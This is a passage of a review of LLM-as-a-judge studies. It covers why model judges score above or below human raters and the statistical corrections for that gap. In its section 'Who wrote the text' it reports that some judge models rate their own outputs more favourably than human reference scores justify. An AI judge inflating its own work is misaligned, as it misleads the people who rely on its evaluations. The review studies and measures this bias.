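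The type of human panel doesn't predict the direction of the gap either. Trained raters gave higher scores than the models on school essays and lower scores than GPT-4o-mini on office documents. Professionals gave higher scores than Claude on business advice, while payment experts and legal examiners gave lower scores than their model judges. No researcher varied only the panel in these comparisons, so the effect of training or expertise on the gap remains unclear.

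There seems to be no meta-analysis of signed gaps between model and human scores. The review of 134 healthcare studies summarised correlations and other measures of agreement, and Yang and colleagues' hand-checked sample of 70 papers also concerned correlations, so neither can show whether models tend to score higher or lower than people.

Counting the rows in a table like the one above can't replace a meta-analysis, because rows that share the same essays and human raters are not independent. If 11 judges are compared with the same two raters, and those raters are lenient, all 11 gaps will be pushed in the same direction. A meta-analysis would have to treat those gaps as a cluster and allow the true gap to differ from task to task. With so few tasks, its estimate of the average gap would be very uncertain. The average would also be of little use to someone whose own task might be at either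 end of the range.

Selective reporting also makes the question harder to answer. Many studies, including the Report Cards study, publish a correlation or an absolute error but leave out the average scores from models and people. Researchers are more likely to report a gap between those averages when it is striking, and they sometimes put it in the title. Published gaps are therefore probably larger than the typical gap, and near-zero gaps like GPT-5.1's may be more common in practice than in the literature.

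## What makes a model score lower or higher than people?

Researchers have proposed several causes for the gap, and each would produce a different pattern. If people give nearly everything the top score, a model can only match them or score lower. A model that avoids both ends of the scale will score strong items lower than people do and weak items higher. If a model gives more weight than people do to spelling, length or a familiar style, the gap will vary with the kind of text and who wrote it. If the prompt causes the gap, rewording it should change the gap. Several of these causes can operate in the same study, which makes them hard to separate.

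### Human scores near the top of the scale

SummEval's fluency ratings show how a ceiling in human scores works. In the score distributions in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 88% of the experts' fluency ratings were 5s, compared with 1% of Gemini-Flash's. The share of each score also gives the averages:

Experts: (0.02 × 2) + (0.08 × 3) + (0.02 × 4) + (0.88 × 5) = 4.76

Gemini-Flash: (0.18 × 2) + (0.54 × 3) + (0.27 × 4) + (0.01 × 5) = 3.11

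The experts' average was only a quarter of a point from the top, so any large gap had to be downwards. But the ceiling doesn't explain why the gap was 1.65 points, since a model that gave every summary a 5 would have been only 0.24 points away. It doesn't explain the other dimensions either. These averages come from the same distributions:

| Dimension | Experts | Gemini-Flash | Gemini-Flash, four examples | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, four examples | Mistral-v3 |
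|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.76 | 3.11 | 4.59 | 3.40 | 4.45 | 4.33 |
| Consistency | 4.67 | 4.08 | 4.66 | 3.98 | 4.43 | 4.95 |
| Relevance | 3.79 | 2.66 | 3.25 | 2.56 | 3.55 | 4.94 |
| Coherence | 3.46 | 2.58 | 3.13 | 3.12 | 3.81 | 4.41 |

On relevance and coherence, only about a quarter of the experts' ratings were 5s, so a model could have scored higher than they did. Gemini-Flash still averaged more than a point lower than the experts on relevance and almost a point lower on coherence. Mistral-v3 averaged about a point higher on both.

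The "four examples" columns give the results when the prompt included four randomly chosen examples with the experts' scores. Gemini-Flash's average for fluency rose from 3.11 to 4.59, which removed nine tenths of the gap with the experts. Four examples are unlikely to teach a model to recognise fluent sentences, so Gemini-Flash could probably already recognise them but used the scale differently from the experts.

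The examples may have taught the model little more than how often to give a 5, however. If all four were fluency ratings, they would all have been 5s about 60% of the time (0.88⁴), and a model could raise its average just by copying them. Gemini-Flash's correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60, but that figure pools all four dimensions. Learning that fluency usually gets a 5 and relevance a 4 would raise a pooled correlation without any better judgment of individual summaries. The examples can also push a model too far. GPT-4o went from 0.34 points below the experts on coherence to 0.35 points above them. (The results with examples come from a sample of at most 300 instances, so small differences may be noise.)

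Ceiling effects will probably matter more as the texts improve. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three students of Korean language and literature score 24 essays by language models and six by school students. The raters gave the models' essays the maximum score for spelling in all 72 ratings, and for suitable register in 70 of 72. On criteria like these, an LLM judge can hardly ever score higher than the human panel.

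A model can still match human raters when nearly everything earns the top score. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), three researchers and OpenAI's o1 rated feedback on programming students' answers. Nearly all the feedback earned the top score for conversational tone, and o1's score exactly matched each researcher's on 91% to 95% of it. When people give the top score, a model can differ only by scoring lower, but something else has to cause the difference.

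### Scores squeezed towards the middle

Compression is one candidate, but regression to the mean can look the same.

*LLM Judges as Raters* includes a check that avoids this problem. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Those essays had only one set of human scores, so part of that swing is an artefact. For the English essays, the study could use one rater's scores for sorting and the other's for comparison. The results were:

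| English essays | Median slope, as a share of the score range | Judges' average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (opinion essays) | −14% | −24% |
| Set 2 | No compression | −14% |
| Set 7 (short narratives) | −27% | −31% |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | +8% | −8% |

A negative slope means that the judges became harsher, relative to the second rater, as the essays got better. All 11 judges had negative slopes on sets 1 and 7. On set 8, the typical judge was relatively more lenient on the better essays.

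Compression appeared on the two sets with the largest average gaps, so lower scores for good essays may account for part of those gaps, though four sets are too few to be sure. Compression can't fully explain why the judges scored lower than people, because they also did so on set 2, which had no compression, and on set 8, where the pattern reversed.

Newer models show a similar pattern on university work. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. On average, every model marked several points lower than examiners on essays the examiners had given 75 out of 100, and several points higher on essays they had given 50. Models and examiners agreed most closely on marks from the upper 50s to the low 60s.

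The researchers tried prompts with the full marking rubric and the expected spread of marks, and used the best prompt for each model, so a poor prompt is an unlikely explanation. But they grouped the essays by human mark and then compared the models with those same marks, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the effect. The models matched the examiners' degree class for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of Nottingham's and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan's. Cambridge's marks had the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan's the widest, so we would expect this order if the models' marks stay near the middle.

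The most detailed test of possible remedies is in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026). Four models scored 597 drawings from a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores range from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the sample had about 100 drawings at each level. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5.

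Errors at either end of a scale can only go toward the middle, so any imperfect rater would make some errors in that direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. The image model had the same scale limits, but 25.6% of its scores erred toward the middle, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. The difference is statistically significant but modest. When they fitted a line to each model's scores against the human scores, GPT-5's slope was only 0.05 lower.

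GPT-5 gave its top score of 5 to 26 drawings with a human score of 4, but to only 22 with a human score of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that GPT-5 can recognise the extremes but avoids using them. A more natural reading is that it fails to tell 4s from 5s, at least by the human scorers' standard.

They also tried two changes to the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | Exact matches on human 0s | Exact matches on human 5s |
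|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric and 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| No medical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The 30 examples, five for each score, helped a lot at the top of the scale and a little at the bottom, but nearly half the best drawings still got less than a 5. The third prompt left out medical language to test whether it was making the model cautious. The scores got worse, so caution about medical judgments is probably not the cause.

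Zhang and colleagues suggest that compression comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for producing answers people prefer. Human raters often avoid extreme scores, and the model might learn the same habit. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after that stage, which their experiment doesn't do. Models trained this way also don't always avoid extreme scores. In the field experiment at Gap, GPT-4o-mini gave a perfect score to 68% of one kind of document.

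### Different weights for different faults

A model and a person may mark an essay down for the same faults but by different amounts. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, looked for such differences in three sets of essays scored by six models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. Kundu and Barbosa also worked on this study, which follows on from theirs and uses two of the same essay sets.

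Mathew and colleagues found that the models generally used a narrower range of scores than people did, then read essays on which a model and a person disagreed widely. Many of those with low human scores were readable but short, with little support for their claims. The models tended to score them slightly higher than people did, often noting that they at least addressed the question. Essays with the top human score often contained small mistakes, and a grammar checker found at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay with that score. The models mentioned such errors in their comments and gave these essays lower scores than people had.

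Mathew and colleagues conclude that models overrate short or undeveloped essays and punish minor errors too heavily in good ones. The evidence for this is weak, because a judge that merely compressed its scores towards the middle would produce the same observations. People gave short essays low scores, so any judge that scores the weakest essays too high will seem to favour short ones. Likewise, any judge that rarely gives the top score will mark down essays that people thought excellent. It will seem to be punishing minor errors, because nearly every essay by a schoolchild contains a spelling mistake that it can mention. Regression to the mean makes the compression look larger. The two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.72 on the American school essays, so even a perfect judge would appear to pull each score 28% of the way towards the average.

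The models' comments don't settle the question either. Essays that the models criticized more got lower scores, but each model wrote its score and its explanation in the same answer, so the criticism may partly be a justification of the score. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets cannot test whether people are more tolerant of small errors in a well-developed essay. A direct test would be to give people and models two copies of the same essay, one with its spelling corrected, and compare how much the correction raises each group's scores.

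In the University of Cambridge study, the models gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, and these features affected their marks more than the examiners' marks. This can be reconciled with the finding about short essays if the two human panels weighted length differently. Human scores for the school essays rose steeply with length, so a model that rewarded length only moderately would tend to score short essays higher than people did. University examiners may care much less about length, in which case the same model would favour long essays more than they did.

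Other evidence also suggests that models reward polished writing. *AI as Essay Grader*, a summary of research at the Technical University of Munich, reports that teachers paid particular attention to the logic of the plot and the quality of the main part, while GPT-4 tended to reward polished language and neat formatting. If that is common, models should score rough writing with good ideas lower than people do, and smooth writing with poor content higher. This would fit both the low scores for school essays and the high scores for the Polish legal judgments, which read well but cited the law wrongly. This explanation is only a conjecture, since those studies differed in many ways besides how well written the texts were.

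Models might also score schoolchildren's essays lower than people do because they apply adult standards. Mathew and colleagues tried stating the student's school year in the prompt. This sometimes brought the scores slightly closer to the human ones, but not consistently across models and essay sets, so the lack of the student's age in the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause.

People also differ in how much weight they give to similar observations. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, human assessors sometimes gave different scores to essays on which they had made identical or similar comments, though the scores mostly differed by no more than a point.

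### Who wrote the text

The study of programming feedback shows most clearly that the same judge can be too harsh or too lenient depending on who wrote the text. Chen and colleagues had nine teaching assistants write 270 pieces of feedback on students' explanations of short programs, and had o1 write another 90. The three researchers rated all 360 without knowing which were o1's. They used five criteria, each worth up to 2 points, such as whether the feedback acknowledged what the student had got right and whether it avoided giving away the answer. The human reference score, out of 10, was the sum of the researchers' median ratings on the five criteria.

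The researchers gave o1's feedback an average score of 8.50 and the nine assistants' feedback an average of about 7.9. When o1 rated the same feedback with the same rubric, it scored the assistants' feedback lower than the researchers had and its own feedback higher. Both differences were statistically significant.

Uniform strictness or leniency doesn't fit o1's ratings, because it would produce errors in the same direction for both groups. Compression doesn't fit either, because it would have narrowed the difference between the groups, and o1 widened it. A preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain the ratings, since the researchers rated an assistant who averaged 65 words far above one who averaged 22, but o1 rated the two about equally.

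Still, the study can't show that o1 favoured its feedback because o1 had written it. The researchers had practised applying the rubric together in three rounds, while o1 had only the written version. If o1 interpreted the rubric differently from the researchers, it may have written feedback to suit that interpretation and then scored it highly for the same reason. The data are from late 2024, and Chen and colleagues tested only one judge in full.

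Measuring self-preference properly means separating it from two other things. A model may give its own answers high scores because they really are better, or because it gives everyone high scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with a regression. Leaving out some terms, it is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise. The constant a measures how lenient or strict the judge is, and b measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-preference, g, is how much higher a judge scores its own text than someone else's text with the same human score. Another term measures the same preference for texts by models from the judge's family.

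In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, with scores between 0 and 1 and no constant. If the human score is 0.5, the judge gives another model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.65. Now suppose the human scores average 0.3 for the judge's own texts and 0.6 for the other model's. The judge's averages are then 0.49 for its own texts and 0.48 for the other model's. Comparing only these two averages would show almost no self-preference, although the judge adds a quarter of the scale to the scores of its own texts. If the judge's own texts were better than the other model's, the same comparison would exaggerate the bias.

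Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models that each answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers. Three trained annotators supplied the human scores on six dimensions, including completeness and helpfulness. Self-preference was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which gave its own answers lower scores than the human ratings would predict.

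The method depends on how well the human scores measure quality. If they contain random error, the regression underestimates b, and g includes some of the remaining difference in quality. A strong model would then seem to favour itself and a weak one to mark itself down. This could explain some of the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models. The annotators' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, but this probably understates the ratings' reliability, because most scores were high and all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time.

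A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. This familiarity bias could lead a judge to give low scores to unusual text, such as children's essays or the clumsy synthetic speeches in the debate study. But clumsy text is also worse, so those low scores are weak evidence of the bias.

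Self-preference can explain a scoring gap only in studies where the judging model, or a closely related model, wrote some of the texts. Even in those studies its effect may be small, as it was in the study of merchant risk.

### The prompt and the way of reading the score

Some changes to the prompt or settings shift a model's scores a lot, but sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, has almost no effect on their level. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared a temperature of 0.7 with a temperature of 0, at which the model nearly always picks the most probable output. No judge's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, much less than the differences between judges. The lower temperature also made repeated scores more consistent.

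Rubric wording matters more, at least in some cases. On the first set of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 33% of the score range with the original rubric and 26% with a reworded one. The ranking of judges by harshness also changed, so rewording affected some judges more than others.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models' ratings are sensitive to superficial details of a rubric, such as the order of its levels and the labels for its scores. These details could raise or lower scores, so they are a better explanation for disagreement between two studies than for a general tendency to score low. The same is true of the choice of scale, which changed some models' ratings in the grading-scale study.

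Asking for reasoning before the score has mixed effects. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often a model's rating on SummEval was at least as close to the other experts' ratings as a left-out expert's rating was. Asking for reasoning raised this share from 49% to 67% for GPT-4o but lowered it from 48% to 46% for Gemini-Flash. Adding four scored examples worked better for both models, raising the shares to 74% and 76%.

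A reference answer without a score may help much less than scored examples do. GPT-4o marked the Polish exam far more generously than the examiners did, even though it had a reference answer. A reference answer describes what good work contains, but it doesn't show how many points to take off for a false citation. Scored examples do show this, but they don't help reliably on every task. Mathew and colleagues found only modest and inconsistent gains from adding two scored essays.

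Using the most likely digit instead of the expected value can change an individual item's score, as in the football summary example. The average gap will change much less if these differences go both ways. But a judge that usually gives more probability to scores above its most likely digit than below it would look harsher when researchers keep only that digit.

Two models given the same prompt can also score very differently, which none of these settings explains. In the Portuguese study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than version 4.5 did with the same rubric. Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The most likely cause is a change in training between versions, but the study used a hosted service, so changes in the software around the models could also explain the differences.

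### Which causes have experimental support?

The evidence is strongest for the effect of scored examples, because researchers added them and measured how the scores changed. The examples moved the average scores towards the experts' on most SummEval comparisons and reduced score compression in the clock drawings. Experiments also show that rubric wording affects severity and that temperature has little effect on it.

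There is good evidence that compression and self-preference occur, but not yet for what causes them. The two-rater check shows that compression is real on some essays, and the regression makes it less likely that high scores for good answers are mistaken for favouritism. Neither method shows what in a model's training produces the pattern, or why it appears with some judges or sets of essays and not others. The effect of a ceiling in the human scores follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment, but it explains only the direction of the gap between model and human scores.

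The claims about minor errors, familiar text and human feedback in training are still conjectures. Researchers could test the familiarity claim by having a model rewrite people's essays in its own style without changing the content. If the judge's scores then rose and a human panel's did not, style would be the cause.

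## How can a difference in level be corrected?

The simplest correction is to have people score a sample of the items, measure the gap between their scores and the model's, and adjust the model's other scores by that amount. A constant gap doesn't affect how one judge ranks items, so correction matters mainly when someone reports an average as a level of quality, applies a fixed pass mark, or compares scores from different judges. For example, two equally good systems will seem to differ if a harsh judge scores one and a neutral judge scores the other.

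### Three corrections fitted on anchor items

Anchors are items that people have scored so that researchers can fit a correction. There are three standard ways to use them.

Subtracting the mean gap shifts every model score by the same amount, which is +0.67 for the six summaries.

Linear equating replaces each model score m with a + bm. This shifts the scores and also stretches or shrinks their spread, which can undo compression. One way to choose a and b is to give the corrected scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. Another is to fit a least-squares regression that predicts human scores from model scores, which leaves the corrected scores less spread out than the human ones.

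Equipercentile mapping replaces each model score with the human score at the same percentile. If 60% of the model's scores are 3 or lower, and 60% of the human scores are 4 or lower, a 3 becomes a 4. The mapping can follow any rising curve, so it can correct a model that scores too low only at the top of the scale.

For the six summaries, the results are similar:

| Model score | Mean gap | Linear, matching the spread | Linear, regression | Equipercentile |
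|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 4.87 | 4.79 | 4.75 |

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested the corrections on its Portuguese essays, which have scores from 0 to 1,000. It fitted each one on 100 anchors, measured the root mean square error on 400 other essays, and repeated this for 200 random splits of the data. Averaged over the 12 judges, the errors were:

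| Correction | Error on new essays (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean gap | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 |

The most flexible method did worst of the three. The study attributes this to overfitting, which means that the curve followed accidental features of the 100 anchors. That may have contributed, but the result is about what one would expect without any overfitting. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them averaged 0.515. Corrected scores with the same mean and spread as the human scores would then have an error of:

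180 × √[2 × (1 − 0.515)] = 177

For a regression line, the error would be:

180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154

These are almost exactly the errors for equipercentile mapping and linear equating, so the study's linear method was probably a regression. A judge that ranks essays only moderately well puts many of them in the wrong part of the scale. Spreading its scores as widely as the human scores makes those mistakes larger, while regression keeps them closer to the average.

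The second formula also shows why no method brings the error near zero. A correction changes the level and spread of the scores but adds no information about which essays are better. An error of 90 points, half the human standard deviation, would require a correlation of 0.87. Part of the remaining error is noise in the human scores, which no judge could predict.

Ignoring the judge and giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points. The uncorrected judges did worse than this baseline, and the best correction improved on it by only 14%.

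### How many anchors, and which ones?

Estimating the mean gap takes few anchors. In the same study, the error after subtracting it was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of s, the expected error with n anchors is about s√(1 + 1/n). With s = 159.6, this formula matches all three results, and under it, adding anchors beyond 100 would reduce the error by less than one point.

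More flexible corrections need more data. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with a small neural network that could fit a curve. The test used a simulated judge, and GPT-4's scores stood in for human ones. With 100 anchors, the two corrections had about the same absolute error. With 1,500, the network's error was only 0.04 points lower (0.320 compared with 0.359 on a scale of 1 to 5), even though the simulated judge's scores followed a curve, which favoured the network.

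Other evidence is more favorable to equipercentile mapping. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 correction methods on five datasets with five-point scales, using judges that included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. A version of equipercentile mapping ranked first overall. It reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and left the rank correlation with human scores at 0.494.

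The two studies used different measures. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily than absolute error does. Subasic and colleagues also measured how closely the corrected scores matched the human distribution, and equipercentile mapping is designed to produce that match. On absolute error alone, another method did slightly better (0.52). Regression is therefore better for predicting individual scores, and equipercentile mapping is better for reproducing the overall distribution of human scores.

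The anchors should be a random sample of the items the judge will score. If a team picks outputs that people liked, regression to the mean will exaggerate the judge's harshness. The rubric also has to stay the same. When the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* gave the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge.

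Each dimension often needs its own correction. *Judging the Judges*, presented in April 2026, compared a language model's ratings of school writing with a human expert's. The two were about equally severe overall, but the model was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. A correction based on the overall gap would have left both differences almost unchanged.

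### What correction does at a pass mark

The essay study also counted wrong decisions at a pass mark of 600, using Nova Lite, the harshest of its cheaper judges. The percentages are shares of all essays, and "wrongly" means contrary to the human score:

| Correction | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean gap | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
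| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Before correction, the judge made more wrong pass/fail decisions than passing every essay would have. The human markers must have passed at least 56% of the essays, so passing them all would have been wrong for at most 44%. Correction cut the judge's errors by more than half, but about one decision in four was still wrong. The study concludes that none of its judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

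The three corrections give similar totals because, at a pass mark, each only moves the threshold. Nova Lite scored 148 points too low on average, so adding 148 points and requiring 600 is the same as requiring 452 on the original scale. Correcting scores with any rising curve also only moves the threshold, because the essays stay in the same order. Equipercentile mapping put the threshold where wrong passes equalled wrong fails, so the judge passed the same share of essays as the markers did. With the other two methods, it passed 6% more.

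A team that cares only about pass/fail decisions can skip the correction and choose a threshold on the judge's own scale, based on which kind of error is worse. A company screening medical advice might tolerate failing many good answers to avoid passing a dangerous one.

### When the model changes

A correction applies to one version of a model. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays:

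| Change of judge | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a user can't predict the next change. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its students' average score fall by 133 points, or 0.74 human standard deviations, even if their writing hadn't changed.

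Score shifts between model versions are fairly easy to detect. *LLM Judges as Raters* proposes keeping a fixed set of essays, having the new version score them, and comparing each essay's old and new scores with a paired t-test. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

Twenty essays are enough because both models score the same essays, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. The standard deviation of the score changes was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of models. With a standard deviation of 100 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 100 / √20 = 22 points, and a shift of 133 points is six times that.

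The check needs only the old version's saved scores, so no new human scores are required. If the set includes human-scored anchors, they can also be used to fit the new correction. In simulations with 100 anchors, refitting the correction for each version reduced the false 133-point drop to about zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of cases.

Watching for a change in agreement works less well. A check on weighted kappa with 20 essays had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift, and kappa doesn't show whether scores rose or fell.

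### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages works when every rater has scored the same items. If raters scored different items, a low average may mean a harsh rater or weak items. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, separates the two by estimating the quality of every item and the severity of every rater together. For a rating scale with categories k, it is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

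Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The item's quality is θ, the difficulty of getting a high score on the dimension is δ, and the rater's severity is α. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. A larger α makes the higher of any two neighbouring scores less likely.

Suppose the thresholds for scores 2 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and δ is 0. The expected scores for two invented summaries are then:

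| Summary | Rater with α = 0 | Rater with α = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good (θ = 1) | 3.87 | 3.00 | −0.87 |
| Excellent (θ = 4) | 4.92 | 4.79 | −0.13 |

The same severity lowers the first summary's score by almost a point and the second's by very little, because the second is so good that even a harsh rater usually gives it a 5. Subtracting a constant gap can't reproduce this difference.

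The equation depends only on the differences between its terms, so adding 1 to every θ and every α changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to fix a zero point. If they set the human raters' severity to zero, each model's α is its severity relative to them.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed models on a human scale by keeping the comment scores and question difficulties from human ratings and estimating each model's severity. A severe model here is one that is slow to call a comment hateful. The data came from a collection of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of model capability, so more capable models tended to be more severe.

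A single severity value for each model would not capture all of the difference from human raters. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to nine models' ratings alone, the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further from the milder ones than on the human scale.

Removing severity also doesn't make raters agree about quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to SummEval's human ratings and another to the ratings of 17 open language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the analysis included only the three human experts and the seven larger models. Excluding the crowdworkers, whose ratings were almost unrelated to the experts', probably explains much of that difference.

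The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. A judge that scores almost at random needs different treatment from one that is merely harsh. When every judge has scored every item, simple averages may be enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, simple averages ranked the judges by severity in the same order as the Rasch model.

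### Bridge

Bridge, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in August 2025, corrects for features of the text as well as for level. It assumes that each answer has a hidden human preference score, Zʰ, and that the judge's hidden score, Zˡ, is:

Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

The Xs are features such as length, and each γ measures how much a feature moves the judge's score when the human preference stays the same. Fitting the model takes three steps:

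1. Find the judge's probability for each possible score, from its token probabilities or from repeated answers.
2. Convert these probabilities to a single hidden score for each answer.
3. On the answers with human ratings, fit an ordinal regression that predicts the human rating from the judge's hidden score and the features.

An ordinal regression estimates the cut-offs on a hidden scale where people move from one rating to the next. It can therefore learn that people tend to give a 5 to answers that this judge usually rates 4. It outputs a probability for each human rating, which also shows how uncertain the correction is.

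Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, which people had rated on a five-point scale, and on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge predicted the human ratings more accurately than the raw judges did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The paper shows these gains in graphs but doesn't give figures for them. Most of the improvement came from the basic version, which uses no features.

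On BigGen Bench, the paper reports a length coefficient of −0.39 for GPT-4.1 and −0.83 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. If people value two answers equally but one is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's odds of exceeding any given score would be 32% lower with GPT-4.1 (since e^−0.39 = 0.68) and 56% lower with GPT-4.1-nano. All six judges had negative length coefficients, which contradicts the common belief that LLM judges favour long answers more than people do.

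This result may be misleading because the equation for Zˡ has no term for random error in the judge's score. Suppose longer answers are better, and the judge measures quality imprecisely but has no bias about length. Length then contains information about quality that the judge's score lacks, so it helps predict the human ratings, and the regression estimates a bias against length that doesn't exist. The apparent bias would be larger for weaker judges, as it was here. This affects the interpretation of the coefficients but not the accuracy of the corrected scores.

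The predictions can be less accurate if the equation has the wrong form. In simulations, the estimated probabilities of human ratings were off by an average of 0.002 when the form was correct, 0.045 when the effect of the features had a moderate curve, and 0.117 when the curve was extreme.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a similar approach to judges that choose between two answers. It corrects a judge's stated confidence separately for different kinds of comparison, such as those where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. Across five datasets, this raised the share of choices that matched human preferences by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

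### Correcting an average with few human labels

Often the goal is only to know how good a system's outputs are on average. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines many model scores with a few human ones to estimate this. Suppose a model scores 1,000 outputs and gives them an average of 3.4. On 100 other outputs from the same system, the model's average is 3.5 and the human average is 4.1. The estimate is:

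3.4 + (4.1 − 3.5) = 4.0

This is the same answer as adding the mean gap to every score. What the method adds is a standard error that accounts for uncertainty in both samples. If the model scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the differences between human and model scores have one of 0.8, then:

standard error = √(0.9² / 1,000 + 0.8² / 100) = 0.085

The 95% interval runs from 3.83 to 4.17. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human-scored set measures the model's systematic error, and each extra model score reduces the variance without adding bias. This holds only if the human-scored outputs are a random sample of the outputs the model scores.

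If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, adding the 1,000 model scores improves precision only as much as adding about 39 human scores would. The 100 human scores alone would give an average of 4.1 with a standard error of 0.10, and reducing that error to 0.085 would take about 139 human scores. Nearly 90% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 differences, so more model scores would do little to reduce it.

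A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. If the differences vary more than the human scores do, it would be better to ignore the model. A refinement avoids this by giving the model's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the other outputs − model average on the anchors)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's ratings. The best weight here is 0.66, which gives an estimate of 4.03 with a standard error of 0.078.

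A pass rate can also be corrected using the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge passes 70% of the outputs that people would pass and 10% of those they would fail. If it passes 50% of a large set, the corrected pass rate is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 67%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of correction with prediction-powered inference and derives conditions under which the latter has a smaller variance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than human ratings alone, but only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true pass rate.

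### What if the human scores are the biased ones?

All these methods move the model's scores towards the human ones, even when the human scores are too generous. The markers of the Portuguese essays may have been lenient, in which case correcting a strict model to match them would only make it lenient too. *LLM Judges as Raters* acknowledges this and treats the human scores as a reference point for the scale, not as the truth.

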